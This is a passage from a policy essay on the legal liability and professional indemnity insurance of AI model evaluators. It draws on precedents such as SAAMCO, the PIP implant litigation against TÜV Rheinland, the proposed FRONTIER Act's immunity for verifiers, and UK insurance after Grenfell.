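An evaluator that owes the claimant a duty and has been negligent is still not liable for every loss that follows. In the SAAMCO case (1996), lenders sued valuers who had overvalued properties before the market fell. The Lords held that someone who provides information is normally responsible only for the consequences of that information being wrong. Lord Hoffmann gave the example of a doctor who carelessly tells a mountaineer that an injured knee is fit. The mountaineer goes on an expedition he would otherwise have avoided and suffers an injury unrelated to the knee. The doctor is not liable, because the injury would have happened even if the knee had been sound.

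In *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton* (2021), the Supreme Court put more emphasis on the purpose of the advice. Auditors had wrongly told a building society that it could use an accounting method that made its finances look less volatile. When the mistake came to light, the society no longer had enough capital and had to close long-term interest-rate contracts at great cost. The auditors were liable because the society had needed their advice to decide whether it could safely hold those contracts. The court halved the damages because the society was also at fault.

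On this approach, Model K's evaluator is responsible only for losses from hacking, because its certificate covered only hacking. If the model also helped someone make a poison, the evaluator would probably owe nothing for that harm, even if a correct hacking score would have stopped the release. A narrow certificate therefore limits the losses an evaluator might have to pay for.

The claimant must also prove that a competent report would have changed what happened. Suppose the river in the flood example rises to 13.20 m, worse than the design flood. Floors built at the correct level of 13.00 m would still have been under 200 mm of water, but the actual floors, at 12.30 m, are under 900 mm. If the deeper water causes £2.3 million of damage and the shallower water would have caused £1.6 million, the assessor's mistake caused only £700,000 of the loss.

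Darcliffe lost its case at this stage because it could not prove that Glanville's poor work had lost it any money. The High Court accepted that Glanville would have avoided negligence by including a single sentence warning about chalk. But one of Darcliffe's directors had at most skimmed the report, and the judge thought the company would have hired the same second consultant, with the same instructions, even if the report had included the warning.

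Anyone suing an AI evaluator would have serious difficulty proving that its mistake caused their loss. If internal emails showed that Model K's developer would have released it even with a score of 30%, because a competitor was about to launch, the evaluator's mistake would have made no difference. The evaluator could also argue that the criminals would have used another company's model. A law banning release above the threshold would make it much easier to prove that the developer would have withheld the model, but it wouldn't answer the argument about other models.

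### Caps, disclaimers and Scots law

The contract may limit the client's claim to a fixed sum, such as £250,000. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business cannot exclude its liability for death or injury caused by negligence, and it can limit liability for other losses only if the limit is reasonable. Courts often uphold a cap between two businesses that could have negotiated a different one. If an AI developer agreed to a £250,000 cap with an evaluator that had £5 million of insurance, the developer could not claim most of the insured sum. Regulators should therefore check the liability cap as well as the insurance policy.

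When one expert relies on another's work, their disclaimers can leave a gap in responsibility for errors. In Darcliffe's case, the second consultant's report stated that it relied totally on Glanville's and took no responsibility for any shortcomings in it. Glanville's report told third parties not to rely on it without written permission, and the judge held that the second consultant had no legal right to rely on it. The same could happen if an AI evaluator reused another's benchmark results, or if one firm checked another's certificate.

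The simplest remedy is to name the people who may rely on a report and give them a right to enforce the evaluator's contract. English law has allowed this since the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, and Scotland has a similar statute from 2017. An evaluator could also sign a separate agreement with the regulator. A regulator that wants business customers to be able to claim has to require the evaluator to give them that right before work starts, because few evaluators will volunteer it.

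Scots law is close to English law on negligent advice, but other differences matter here. A promise can be binding in Scotland even if the other side gives nothing in return, so Fife's rule that the checker accepts liability by signing may have more force there than the same words in an ordinary English letter. The Defective Premises Act does not apply in Scotland, so flooded buyers have one fewer way to sue. A Scottish neighbour who sues for nuisance normally has to prove fault, as the House of Lords decided in 1985 in a case about a bakery flooded by a collapsed sewer.

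### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

French courts have been much more willing than English ones to make a certifier compensate people it had no contract with. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled many of its breast implants with a cheap gel not approved for that use. The German company TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system and the design of the implants. It inspected PIP thirteen times between 1997 and 2010 without finding a breach of the rules, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses*. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, by which time PIP had sold nearly a million implants. PIP went into liquidation within weeks, leaving TÜV Rheinland as the obvious defendant.

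In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a medical-device certifier has no general duty to monitor products, but must take all necessary steps if there are signs that a device may break the rules (Wery, 2017, *Dispositif médical non conforme*). The court left compensation to national law. The German patient whose claim had led to the ruling lost her case in Germany a few months later.

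In France, anyone whose fault causes damage must generally pay for it, and the claimant need not prove a separate duty of care. The evidence of fault by PIP's auditors was strong. *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, records that PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 implants meant to contain it. The auditors said they had inspected the purchasing department. The court held that the mismatch was an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit.

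If a developer's electricity bills showed far more training than it had disclosed, an AI evaluator who had looked at the bills and asked no questions would be in much the same position as TÜV. Listing the developer's claims as taken on trust may give the evaluator little protection if it had reason to doubt them.

In February 2021 an appeal court accepted claims from 13,456 women, according to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). It rejected another 6,205 because their documents did not show that they had the model TÜV had certified. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) gives the award as €3,000 each, or about €40 million in total. That May, a Paris court made provisional awards of between €3,000 and €6,000, with final compensation to follow, according to justice.fr (2021). People harmed by an AI model might find it even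 harder than these women did to prove which version was responsible, since many developers update their models without telling users.

In May 2023 the Cour de cassation confirmed TÜV's liability but overturned parts of the appeal judgments and sent them to a court in Lyon. One problem was causation, because the appeal court in Aix had blamed TÜV's failings for implants certified from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and TÜV should have noticed it at an audit in November 2004. TÜV's lawyer complained to the press that the courts were pursuing the certifier when PIP had committed the fraud. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) cites two further rulings, from January and June 2024, that a certifier can be liable if it should have carried out inspections that could have exposed the defect. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) still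 relies on both rulings.

### What the FRONTIER Act would leave open to claims

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would make the largest AI developers hire a licensed IVO. Its approach to liability is almost the opposite of the French courts'. Section 5(q) would protect a licensed IVO from all claims under federal or state law for losses that result when a catastrophic risk of a model it has assessed becomes reality. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct. The section-by-section summary from Rep. Trahan's office does not mention this immunity.

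The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects the makers of emergency vaccines and medicines. Under that law, the defendant must have acted intentionally for a wrongful purpose, knowing there was no justification, and in disregard of a risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit. Recklessness is not enough. The claimant must prove all this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual balance of probabilities. They also can't demand the IVO's internal documents, which would probably contain the best evidence of what it intended, until the court has dealt with any motion to dismiss. An IVO that followed the regulator's rules, guidelines and recommendations could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

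The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with certain weapons, carries out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. Smaller or different harms would remain subject to ordinary state law.

The table compares an IVO with the annual compliance auditor, which gets no immunity under the bill. "Open" means only that the bill does not block the claim. The claimant would still have to win under state law.

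| Claim | Licensed IVO | Compliance auditor |
|---|---|---|
| It leaked the developer's trade secrets | Open | Open |
| Its careless false alarm delayed a launch | Open | Open |
| Its carelessness led to $300 million of damage in a cyberattack that never threatened to become a catastrophe | Open | Open |
| Its carelessness led to $2 billion of damage in a catastrophic cyberattack | Barred | Open |
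| It lied in its report, with the same result | Barred | Open |
| Its carelessness led to 60 deaths in a catastrophe | Barred | Open |
| Its wilful misconduct led to 60 deaths in a catastrophe | Open, in federal court only | Open |

PI insurance could therefore cover an IVO's contracts with developers, smaller incidents and the legal costs of proving its immunity. It would pay almost nothing to the victims of a catastrophe. Even the claims that section 5(q) allows would probably fall under the policy's exclusions for dishonesty and deliberate wrongdoing.

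The boundary would also cause arguments. An attack that did $900 million of damage could expose a careless IVO to ruinous claims, while one that did $1.1 billion might expose it to none. The IVO might argue that the immunity also covered the smaller attack, because there had been a risk of something worse. An insurer would have to price the policy without knowing whether a court would agree. It is also unclear whether the immunity covers the IVO's subcontractors, who would take on its obligations without necessarily holding a licence.

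The compliance auditor would be in the worst position. After a catastrophe, claimants could not sue the IVO that had judged the developer's precautions adequate, but they could sue the auditor that had only checked whether the developer followed them. In many American states, someone who undertakes to protect others can be liable for physical harm if their carelessness increases the danger or if people rely on them. The auditor might argue that its job was too narrow to count as such an undertaking. It could also apply for an IVO licence and argue that the immunity covered all its work on the same model, which the wording does not clearly rule out.

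### Protecting the developer instead

California's failed bill SB 813 would have protected AI developers rather than their evaluators. Fathom, an AI safety non-profit, has promoted the same idea in other states. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes it as voluntary testing by outside panels, with some legal immunity for companies that prove they are following safety standards. A narrower version would protect a certified developer only against claims over misuse by users. The developer would then be protected against claims over the attack on the hospital, but not over the haulage company's loss.

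Shielding a developer from liability encourages it to have its models tested, but also makes a lenient certificate more valuable. If a certificate removed $200 million of expected liability, a developer could pay its evaluator very generously and still save money. Injured people would have more reason to sue the evaluator, which usually has far less money. The FRONTIER Act gives IVOs immunity but leaves injured people free to sue the developer. A law that combined that immunity with SB 813's protection for developers could leave victims with nobody to sue.

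Connecticut's pilot has at most five IVOs, so officials could follow up every assessment and find out how often verifiers are wrong. A legislature should know that error rate before it lets a verifier's approval block a lawsuit.

### Immunity or liability

There is a good case for some immunity. Few organisations can test a frontier model for catastrophic risks, and a non-profit with modest savings could not survive a billion-dollar claim. If insurers refused to cover such claims, the best evaluators might leave the work to large companies or to firms with too few assets to be worth suing. Those that stayed might write reports so cautious that regulators could learn little from them. The House of Lords had a similar worry about classification societies.

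But under section 5(q), an IVO that carelessly approved a dangerous model would be immune after a catastrophe, but a developer could still sue an IVO for sales lost to a careless false alarm. An IVO worried about its finances would therefore have a reason to approve a model. Congress could correct this by protecting IVOs from developers' claims over warnings given honestly and with reasonable care.

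The bill does give IVOs another reason to report problems. If a model it had verified proved unsafe, an IVO could keep its licence provided that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and the developer's failure to act was to blame. Fathom supports the bill partly because verifiers would be "accountable for real-world outcomes". They would be accountable to the regulator, but revoking a licence doesn't compensate an injured patient, and the threat of it is less of a deterrent to an IVO that is about to close anyway.

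In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) would rather require developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers stand to lose their own capital if the risk assessments are wrong. Under section 5(q), an IVO's insurer would have little money at stake in a catastrophe and little reason to examine how well the IVO tests for catastrophic risks.

Even with unlimited liability, an evaluator could pay victims only what its assets and insurance cover. Suppose an evaluator with $10 million of assets and $50 million of insurance contributes to a $2 billion loss. It can pay at most $60 million, or 3% of the loss, whatever the court awards. Liability beyond that would bankrupt the evaluator without compensating anyone.

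The American SAFETY Act (U.S. Code, 2023) gives companies that sell approved anti-terrorism technology a strong defence against product liability claims after an attack. A seller loses this defence if it committed fraud or wilful misconduct when applying for approval. Sellers must also carry liability insurance of a type and amount that the government sets, but their liability cannot exceed that amount.

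Congress could apply the same kind of limit to IVOs but leave out the strong defence. A careless IVO would be liable for any harm within the purpose of its assessment, up to the amount of insurance cover the regulator required, but its liability would be unlimited if it lied. Victims would get at least some money from the IVO and could still pursue the developer for the rest. The insurer would have a reason to examine the IVO's methods and would know the most it could lose on a claim.

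## Setting the insurance terms and checking that cover exists

If a rule only required AI evaluators to carry £5 million of professional indemnity (PI) insurance, they and their insurers could set the other terms so that the policy met the rule but covered almost nothing.

### The limit, the basis and the excess

For buildings, a regulator can roughly match the insurance limit to the possible loss. The UK government did this in 2022, when it backed insurance for people who assess fire risk in the outer walls of blocks of flats. DLUHC, then the housing ministry, set a limit of £2 million for buildings from 11 to 18 metres tall, £5 million up to 30 metres and £10 million above that. Taller blocks usually contain more flats, so a wrong assessment can cost more.

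Frontier models have no equivalent of height, and the worst losses could run to billions, so a regulator has to start from what insurers will sell. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from an American think tank, puts the upper limit of specialist AI policies at $25–50 million per customer. Even OpenAI reportedly has no more than about $300 million of cover for AI risks. Requiring £1 billion of cover would therefore put private evaluators out of business. A requirement of £5 million or £10 million is more realistic. That much cover could pay for many ordinary business losses, such as the haulage company's deleted records, but it would make little difference after a catastrophe.

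The regulator must also choose between a limit for each and every claim and an aggregate limit for the year. A limit for each claim is much better for claimants, but insurers can withdraw it when they get nervous. In 2019 Insurance Times reported that policies for construction firms, which had paid up to £10 million for each claim, now paid up to £10 million in total.

An each-and-every-claim limit also gives less protection if the insurer can treat several claims from one mistake as a single claim. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, writing for the law firm Slaughter and May, warn that it could be hard to decide whether the insurer can do this when an AI tool repeats an error. AI evaluators would face the same problem with their own testing tools. Suppose an evaluator uses the same faulty scoring software for four developers, and each developer loses £3 million. The evaluator's policy has a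 £5 million limit and a £100,000 excess.

| Policy terms | Insurer pays | Evaluator pays |
|---|---|---|
| £5 million for each claim, with four separate claims | £11.6 million | £0.4 million |
| £5 million for each claim, but all four count as one | £5 million | £7 million |
| £5 million in total for the year | £5 million | £7 million |

Combining claims sometimes increases the payout. If 40 customers had each lost £80,000, every separate claim would be smaller than the excess and the insurer would pay nothing. If the losses were combined into a single claim for £3.2 million, the insurer would pay £3.1 million. A regulator could ask for a separate limit for each evaluation but only one excess for each mistake, though insurers would charge for this and might refuse.

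A large excess makes a policy cheaper and gives the evaluator a reason to be careful. But if the evaluator can't pay the excess, the claimant loses that part of the compensation. A non-profit with £50,000 in the bank, for example, cannot meet a £100,000 excess. The policy should therefore require the insurer to pay the claimant in full and recover the excess from the evaluator afterwards. English solicitors' compulsory insurance works much like this.

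The regulator should also require insurers to pay defence costs on top of the policy limit. If lawyers and expert witnesses cost £1.5 million and the policy counts that towards a £5 million limit, only £3.5 million remains for the claimant. The insurer Chubb's *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI* warns that disputes over AI may cost more to defend, because it is hard to show why a system behaved as it did.

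### The work that the policy covers

A PI policy covers the professional activities that it describes, and a vague description makes a dispute more likely. Griffiths & Armour's *Approved Inspectors Professional Indemnity Scheme Update 2022* (2022) told building inspectors that a free-form description of their business would replace the standard one, and advised them to describe all their activities in full. An AI evaluator insured as a "software consultancy" might have trouble getting its insurer to cover a claim about red-teaming.

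The description can also limit which uses of the work are covered. DLUHC's policies covered an external-wall assessment when a lender used it to value a flat, but not when someone used it in a fire risk assessment. An evaluator's policy should cover every use its certificate permits. If the certificate allows a regulator to rely on the result when deciding whether to release a model, a policy that covers only "technical testing" may be too narrow.

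The American law firm Fenwick warns that insurers may be reducing AI cover through narrower definitions like these, as well as through exclusions that policyholders are more likely to notice.

### AI exclusions

American insurers have moved quickly towards excluding AI. The Insurance Services Office (not the ISO that sets international standards) writes standard policy wording for American insurers. Its generative AI exclusion for general liability policies took effect in January 2026. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions that year, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. Some of the exclusions apply to errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, as PI is usually called in the US.

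These figures overstate how much cover has already disappeared, because an insurer with approval for an exclusion doesn't have to use it. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to use its exclusion. But an insurer with approval can add the exclusion at the next renewal.

The broadest AI exclusion would leave an AI evaluator with almost no cover. In April 2026 a lawyer at DAC Beachcroft presented a specimen "absolute" exclusion to a forum of the Lloyd's insurance market. *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026) sets out the clause, which excludes any claim arising from the "use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence by any person or entity", as well as claims arising from the policyholder's own statements about AI. The presentation is not evidence that UK insurers have put this clause into PI policies.

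A flood engineer with this exclusion would lose cover for some claims, such as one over a report written with the help of an AI tool. Model K's evaluator would lose cover for nearly all claims, because every claim over its certificate arises from a developer's use of AI, and the certificate itself is a statement about AI. The policy might still pay if an employee lost a client's confidential papers.

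A court might refuse to read the exclusion so literally if the policy described the insured business as AI evaluation. English judges are reluctant to interpret an exclusion in a way that makes the cover worthless. But a claimant could spend years finding out, and the evaluator might run out of money first. A safer policy would state that the exclusion does not apply to the evaluation services described in the policy.

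Even an exclusion limited to the evaluator's own use of AI could remove much of the evaluator's cover, since many evaluators use AI models to grade answers. Browne Jacobson's *Questions professional indemnity insurers should be asking about their clients' AI usage* points out that PI policies also often exclude losses where the policyholder has signed away the insurer's right to recover money from someone else. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. An evaluator that used an OpenAI model as a grader under those terms could therefore break its own policy.

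### Policies that do cover AI

Some insurers now explicitly cover AI. According to CSIS, CFC added AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026, and Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that the insurer itself has evaluated. Before offering cover, Beazley's underwriters ask customers how they manage AI.

Cover for an AI system that fails is different from cover for the person who carelessly certified it. In one case in Chubb's guide, an outside assurance provider certifies a model that later causes harm. The guide says that the provider's own PI or technology E&O policy would probably respond first, and that disputes are likely over liability caps and over who was entitled to rely on the certificate. An AI evaluator may therefore not need a special product, because an ordinary PI policy can cover its negligence if the policy describes the work properly and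 does not exclude AI.

### How long the cover must last

PI cover is claims-made, meaning that it applies only to claims made during the policy period. Arch Insurance's *RICS 2025 Policy Wording* (2025), a policy for surveyors, also requires the firm to report a claim within that period. How long an evaluator must keep renewing its cover therefore depends on how long people have to sue.

The main rules on time limits for claims are in the Limitation Act 1980 for England and Wales, and in the Prescription and Limitation (Scotland) Act 1973 for Scotland.

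| Type of claim | England and Wales | Scotland |
|---|---|---|
| Client's claim under an ordinary contract | 6 years from the breach (12 if the contract is a deed) | 5 years, usually from when the client could have known of the loss and who caused it; 20 years at most |
| Negligence causing financial loss or property damage | 6 years from the damage or, if later, 3 years from when the claimant could have known of the claim; normally 15 years from the negligent act at most | Same as for contract |
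| Negligence causing personal injury | 3 years from the injury or from when the claimant could have known of the claim; a court can allow longer | Broadly the same |

If the Defective Premises Act applies to flood risk assessments, homeowners in England and Wales have longer to claim. They have 15 years for homes completed since June 2022 and 30 years for older ones.

In the flood example, the river rises eight years after the assessor's report. By then the developer is too late to sue under an ordinary English contract. If nobody could have spotted the wrong flood level earlier, the developer can still sue for negligence until year 11. In Scotland the developer would probably have until year 13. Inverclyde's requirement for ten years of cover could therefore be three years too short.

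Claims against AI evaluators may arrive sooner, since a model can cause harm within days of its release and developers replace their models often. But a certificate's expiry date doesn't shorten the time allowed to sue. Model K's certificate expires in May 2027, and the developer, which relied on it in November 2026, could still bring a contract claim in November 2032. A patient injured by a stolen copy of the model years later would have three years from the injury to sue, if the evaluator owed the patient a duty of care at all. Six years of cover would deal with most claims by clients, but a regulator that wanted to include nearly all English claims for financial loss would have to require fifteen years.

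### When the evaluator closes

An evaluator that stops trading needs run-off cover. Designing Buildings' *Run-off cover for professional indemnity insurance* gives six years as the usual recommended minimum and links it to the six-year limitation period. But the two periods can start at different times. If the flood assessor had closed at the end of year one, six years of run-off cover would have ended in year seven, a year before the flood.

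The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) has made some run-off cover automatic. Its *Professional indemnity insurance requirements* (2024) gives consumers six years of cover after a firm closes, with a total limit of £1 million for all consumer claims. Since July 2025, this cover has applied only if the firm has paid at least part of its premium. RICS has also clarified that firms must buy run-off cover for business clients separately. AI developers are businesses, so the same rule for AI evaluators would not cover them automatically.

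Firms about to fail are the least able to buy run-off cover. The regulator could require every annual policy to include this cover, so that an evaluator has already paid for it by the time it closes. The Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010 lets a claimant pursue an insolvent firm's insurer directly. The claimant gets no better terms than the firm had, so the Act is little help if the policy has expired or excludes AI.

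### Why proof of insurance goes out of date

Suppose that Model K's evaluator buys insurance for each calendar year and shows the regulator its policy when it signs the certificate.

| Date | Event | Effect on cover |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | The evaluator signs the certificate and proves that it has £5 million of cover | The 2026 policy has no AI exclusion |
| January 2028 | The insurer adds an absolute AI exclusion at renewal | The evaluator loses cover for new claims over old work as well as for new work |
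| March 2029 | The developer discovers the scoring mistake and claims £4 million | The 2029 policy applies, and excludes the claim |

The proof of insurance was accurate in 2026, but the policy it described had expired more than two years before the claim. The 2026 policy would have paid only if the evaluator had discovered the problem that year and reported it to the insurer. A claim could also go unpaid if a new insurer refused to cover work done before its policy began.

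The regulator should ask for proof of cover every year until the required period ends. It needs the full policy wording, with every amendment, because a one-page insurance certificate may leave out the exclusions. CSIS describes policies that nominally cover AI losses but pay only a small fraction of the main limit for them. For example, a £5 million policy could include only £250,000 for AI. The regulator should also get the insurer to promise to warn it before cancelling the policy.

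RICS has some influence over insurers because they must sign an agreement with it to join its list. In 2025 it used that agreement to give firms more time to arrange alternative cover. A regulator with only a few dozen evaluators would have less to offer insurers for signing such an agreement, and checking that cover exists cannot make an insurer renew it.

The government's external-wall scheme had a better solution. Each DLUHC policy covered one building for a single premium and did not need renewal. An AI evaluator could similarly buy a policy for each evaluation, with a fixed number of years in which to claim. An insurer that later decided to exclude AI could do so only for new evaluations.

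The DLUHC policies also excluded "late reliance", meaning reliance that began after an external-wall form's five-year validity had ended. A policy could pay if a lender relied on the form in year two and found the mistake in year seven, but not if the lender first relied on it in year six. The same clause would suit AI certificates, which may be valid for only months. A reader who relied on Model K's certificate in April 2027 could claim years later, but one who first relied on it in June 2027, after it had expired, could not.

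Insurers may dislike promising cover for fifteen years when they can't raise the price or change the terms. They may agree only if the limit is low or the government takes some of the risk.

### Duties that certifiers already have

The EU AI Act already requires some AI certifiers to carry insurance. These certifiers, called notified bodies, are organisations that a government has approved to check whether certain AI systems meet the Act's requirements. Under Article 31, they must have "appropriate liability insurance" unless their national government accepts the liability or does the assessment itself. The article does not specify a limit, an excess or how many years the cover must last.

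Notified bodies assess high-risk systems in products such as medical devices and lifts, and some systems that identify or categorise people by their faces or other physical characteristics. They can assess a high-risk product built on a frontier model, but the article does not cover an evaluator that tests the frontier model itself. METR, for example, could test a model for dangerous capabilities without becoming a notified body.

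The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the AI Act's timetable in July 2026 but not Article 31. The requirements for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as biometrics, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Bodies already approved under certain product laws may assess AI if they have passed checks on four parts of Article 31, which include independence and competence but not insurance. The gap may be small in practice, because product laws often have their own insurance rules, and these bodies must apply for full approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

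International standards are more flexible. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires bodies that certify management systems to assess the risks from their work and have adequate arrangements, such as insurance or reserves, to cover their liabilities. ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for auditors of AI management systems, builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1. A certifier could therefore keep £2 million in the bank instead of buying a policy, if its accreditation body agreed that this was adequate.

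*Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers*, published by the AI policy non-profit Partnership on AI, recommends that bodies overseeing AI assurers make an appropriate level of PI cover compulsory, but only if the insurance market is mature enough to provide it. This condition is sensible, but the market must continue to meet it. Much of the established insurance market for UK surveyors and building inspectors disappeared after 2017.

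### Fire-safety cover after Grenfell

On 14 June 2017 a fire in Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats with combustible cladding, killed 72 people. Insurers began to worry about claims over fire safety in other buildings. *Providing PII in difficult times* (Garnett, 2021) reports that surveyors had readily obtained cover for fire safety work before, but that insurers had stopped providing it by the end of 2019. RICS then allowed insurers to exclude fire safety altogether. Because the policies were claims-made, surveyors, including those who had never specialised in fire safety, also lost cover for work they had already finished.

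In May 2021 RICS got insurers to restore the cover for buildings of up to four storeys. Firms that could not buy a policy meeting RICS's rules could apply to a pool underwritten by all the insurers on its list, with a limit of £1 million.

Private building inspectors were in a worse position, because the law did not let them work without insurance. They competed with council inspectors to check plans and sites against the building regulations. Kennedys' *Shortage of Approved Building Inspectors* explains that the Building Act 1984 required them to buy PI insurance from a government-approved scheme. Only two brokers sold this insurance, and the insurer behind one of them withdrew at the end of 2018.

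The inspection firm Aedis was overseeing thousands of projects when its insurance policy expired on 31 May 2019. It could not find another and went into liquidation, as Insurance Times reported in *Approved inspector applies for voluntary liquidation*. The inspectors' trade body said that by that summer three firms responsible for more than 5% of live construction projects had closed. The trade body forecast that 15 firms, with 15% of projects, would have to stop by the end of October.

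The government eventually relaxed the rule. By August 2022 inspectors could buy PI cover at revised levels, with less run-off cover, on the open market, according to Law360's *Approved Inspectors’ Insurance After Grenfell* (2022). Inspectors could keep working, but homeowners had less protection if an inspector closed down.

A similar withdrawal could do more harm to AI evaluation. If the law required insurance and only one insurer covered the few evaluators able to test for a particular biological risk, that insurer could stop the tests completely by declining to renew their cover.

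The third group was the assessors who completed EWS1 forms, which told mortgage lenders about the fire risk of a building's external walls. Many could not get insurance, and without the forms some owners could not sell or remortgage their flats. The government announced a state-backed scheme on 10 February 2021. According to the ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2022), the government accepted unlimited liability and expected losses of about £100 million. The scheme opened on 26 September 2022, 19 months after the announcement and more than five years after the fire.

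The scheme closed 13 months later, on 30 October 2023. Norris (2025), in *Update to Contingent Liability arising from the EWS1 Professional Indemnity Insurance Scheme*, told Parliament that assessors could by then buy broader cover at competitive prices from ordinary insurers. The scheme had sold fewer policies than expected, so the premiums fell short of the costs and expected losses they were meant to cover. The government could still lose up to £70 million, with claims possible until 2038.

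Norris, then a housing minister, credited government action with helping the market to recover. The scheme's own contribution is hard to judge because so few assessors used it. Insurers might have returned anyway, or the prospect of a government competitor might have encouraged them to return. But the scheme came too late for assessors who needed cover in 2019 and 2020.

Surveyors' cover had largely recovered by 2025. *Updates to RICS Professional Indemnity Insurance Requirements and Minimum Policy Wording* (Jensen, Lewis and Thakrar, 2025) reports that the number of insurers on RICS's list had returned to its pre-pandemic level. According to the broker Howden, the minimum wording covered external-wall work by trained assessors on buildings up to 18 metres tall. The recovery took about six years, longer than METR or Apollo Research has existed.

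### If insurers will not sell the cover

A regulator that makes PI insurance compulsory for AI evaluators needs to decide in advance what it will do if insurers withdraw. It has four main options.

| Fallback | Who pays for a mistake | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lower compulsory limit | Insurer up to the limit, then the evaluator or the victims | Useless if insurers exclude AI altogether |
| Mutual or shared pool | Members or participating insurers | Too few evaluators to spread the risk |
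| Reserves | Evaluator | Ties up money, and one claim can use it all |
| State backing | Taxpayers, after any premiums | Slow to set up, and weakens the incentive to be careful |

A lower limit is the easiest change to make. It works if insurers will risk £1 million on an evaluator but not £5 million. After Grenfell, many insurers objected to the type of work, so a lower limit would not have persuaded them to cover it.

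Pools work better in large professions. English solicitors also had one for firms that could not find insurance. *1 October deadline for solicitors' PI leave 409 in mutual pool*, in Insurance Times, reports that 409 firms applied to join it in October 2010. The insurers of thousands of other law firms could share the cost. If 20 AI evaluators each paid £250,000 a year into a pool, one £5 million claim would use up the year's contributions. A fault in a tool they all used could produce several such claims at once.

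AI developers could afford a much larger pool. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) proposes that they form a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its customers, to cover their catastrophic risks. American nuclear operators have had one for decades. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which competes in the AI insurance market, but did the research before joining. If the developers' mutual also insured evaluators, the companies under evaluation would own the insurer that decided which evaluators could work. Developers could instead pay a compulsory levy into an evaluators' fund that they did not control.

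One clear advantage of reserves is that no insurer can withdraw them. An evaluator would have to keep the money in a trust for claimants, or its other creditors might take it if the firm failed. Few non-profits could set aside £5 million without cutting back their research. Reserves are more practical for guaranteeing the excess.

State backing is the only one of the four options that could keep small evaluators working if insurers generally withdrew cover, and still pay substantial claims. The EU AI Act already allows governments to accept liability for notified bodies. To limit the cost, the UK scheme accepted only assessors with approved qualifications and made every assessment subject to audit. An AI scheme could copy both conditions and insure each evaluation separately.

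The government should prepare such a scheme, and agree its wording, limit and premiums, before it makes insurance compulsory. It could then open the scheme as soon as fewer than, say, three evaluators qualified to test for a particular danger could get cover. Another delay of 19 months would be too long, because developers would release several new models in that time.

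## Pricing the risk of evaluator error

An AI evaluator's insurer, whether a private company or the government, has to decide what to charge. People arguing about whether AI is insurable often confuse three risks: that a model harms someone, that an evaluator fails to spot the danger beforehand, and that the evaluator's insurer has to pay a claim over that mistake.

A professional indemnity (PI) insurer prices only the claims it pays, and most missed dangers never lead to one. Nobody may exploit the weakness, the injured person may have no right to sue the evaluator, or any competent evaluator may have missed it too. A claim can also arise when the model has harmed nobody, as when a careless false alarm delays a launch. An insurer could therefore lose money on the evaluator of a safe model while profiting from the evaluator of a dangerous one.

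### How insurers price engineers

Insurers start with an engineering firm's fee income when they set its premium. According to *How a professional indemnity underwriter calculates your premium*, a guide by the broker Lockton, the underwriter (who decides whether to offer cover and at what price) usually applies a base rate to the last financial year's fees from each type of work, then adjusts the total for the firm's contracts, claims record, staff training and risk management. Firms that do riskier work, such as designing basements or advising on fire safety, must fill in extra questionnaires.

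A hypothetical flood consultancy earned £600,000 last year from flood risk assessments and £400,000 from drainage design. At base rates of 3% for the assessments and 5% for the design work, its premium would start at £38,000. A 10% discount for a clean record and well-supervised junior staff would reduce it to £34,200. These rates are plausible for a year when premiums are high. Designing Buildings' *Construction leadership council professional indemnity insurance survey 2022* gives an average premium of 4% of turnover, when premiums had almost quadrupled since the previous renewal.

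Premiums rise more slowly than the limit of cover, presumably because most claims are small. In NimbleFins' *Average Cost of Professional Indemnity Insurance*, a 2026 comparison of UK prices, a £2 million policy cost about six times as much as a £100,000 policy, for 20 times the cover. A limit that applies to each claim costs more than an aggregate limit, since the insurer might have to pay the full amount several times in one year.

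Even with all this information, underwriters disagree. Lockton would not be surprised if ten insurers gave ten very different responses to the same firm.

An AI evaluator can tell an underwriter about its fees, contracts and staff, but the base rate of claims is harder to establish. Insurers work it out from the claims of many similar firms over many years, and AI evaluators are too few and too new to provide that record. The underwriter can't easily use the rate for software consultancies instead, because those firms don't normally certify how dangerous someone else's product is.

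Fee income is also a worse guide to risk for AI evaluators than for engineers. If premiums were proportional to fees, an evaluator that spends three months on a model and charges £1 million would pay twenty times as much as one that spends a few days and charges £50,000, although the quick evaluation is more likely to contain a careless mistake. An underwriter can correct for this with discounts, but only after finding out which methods reduce claims.

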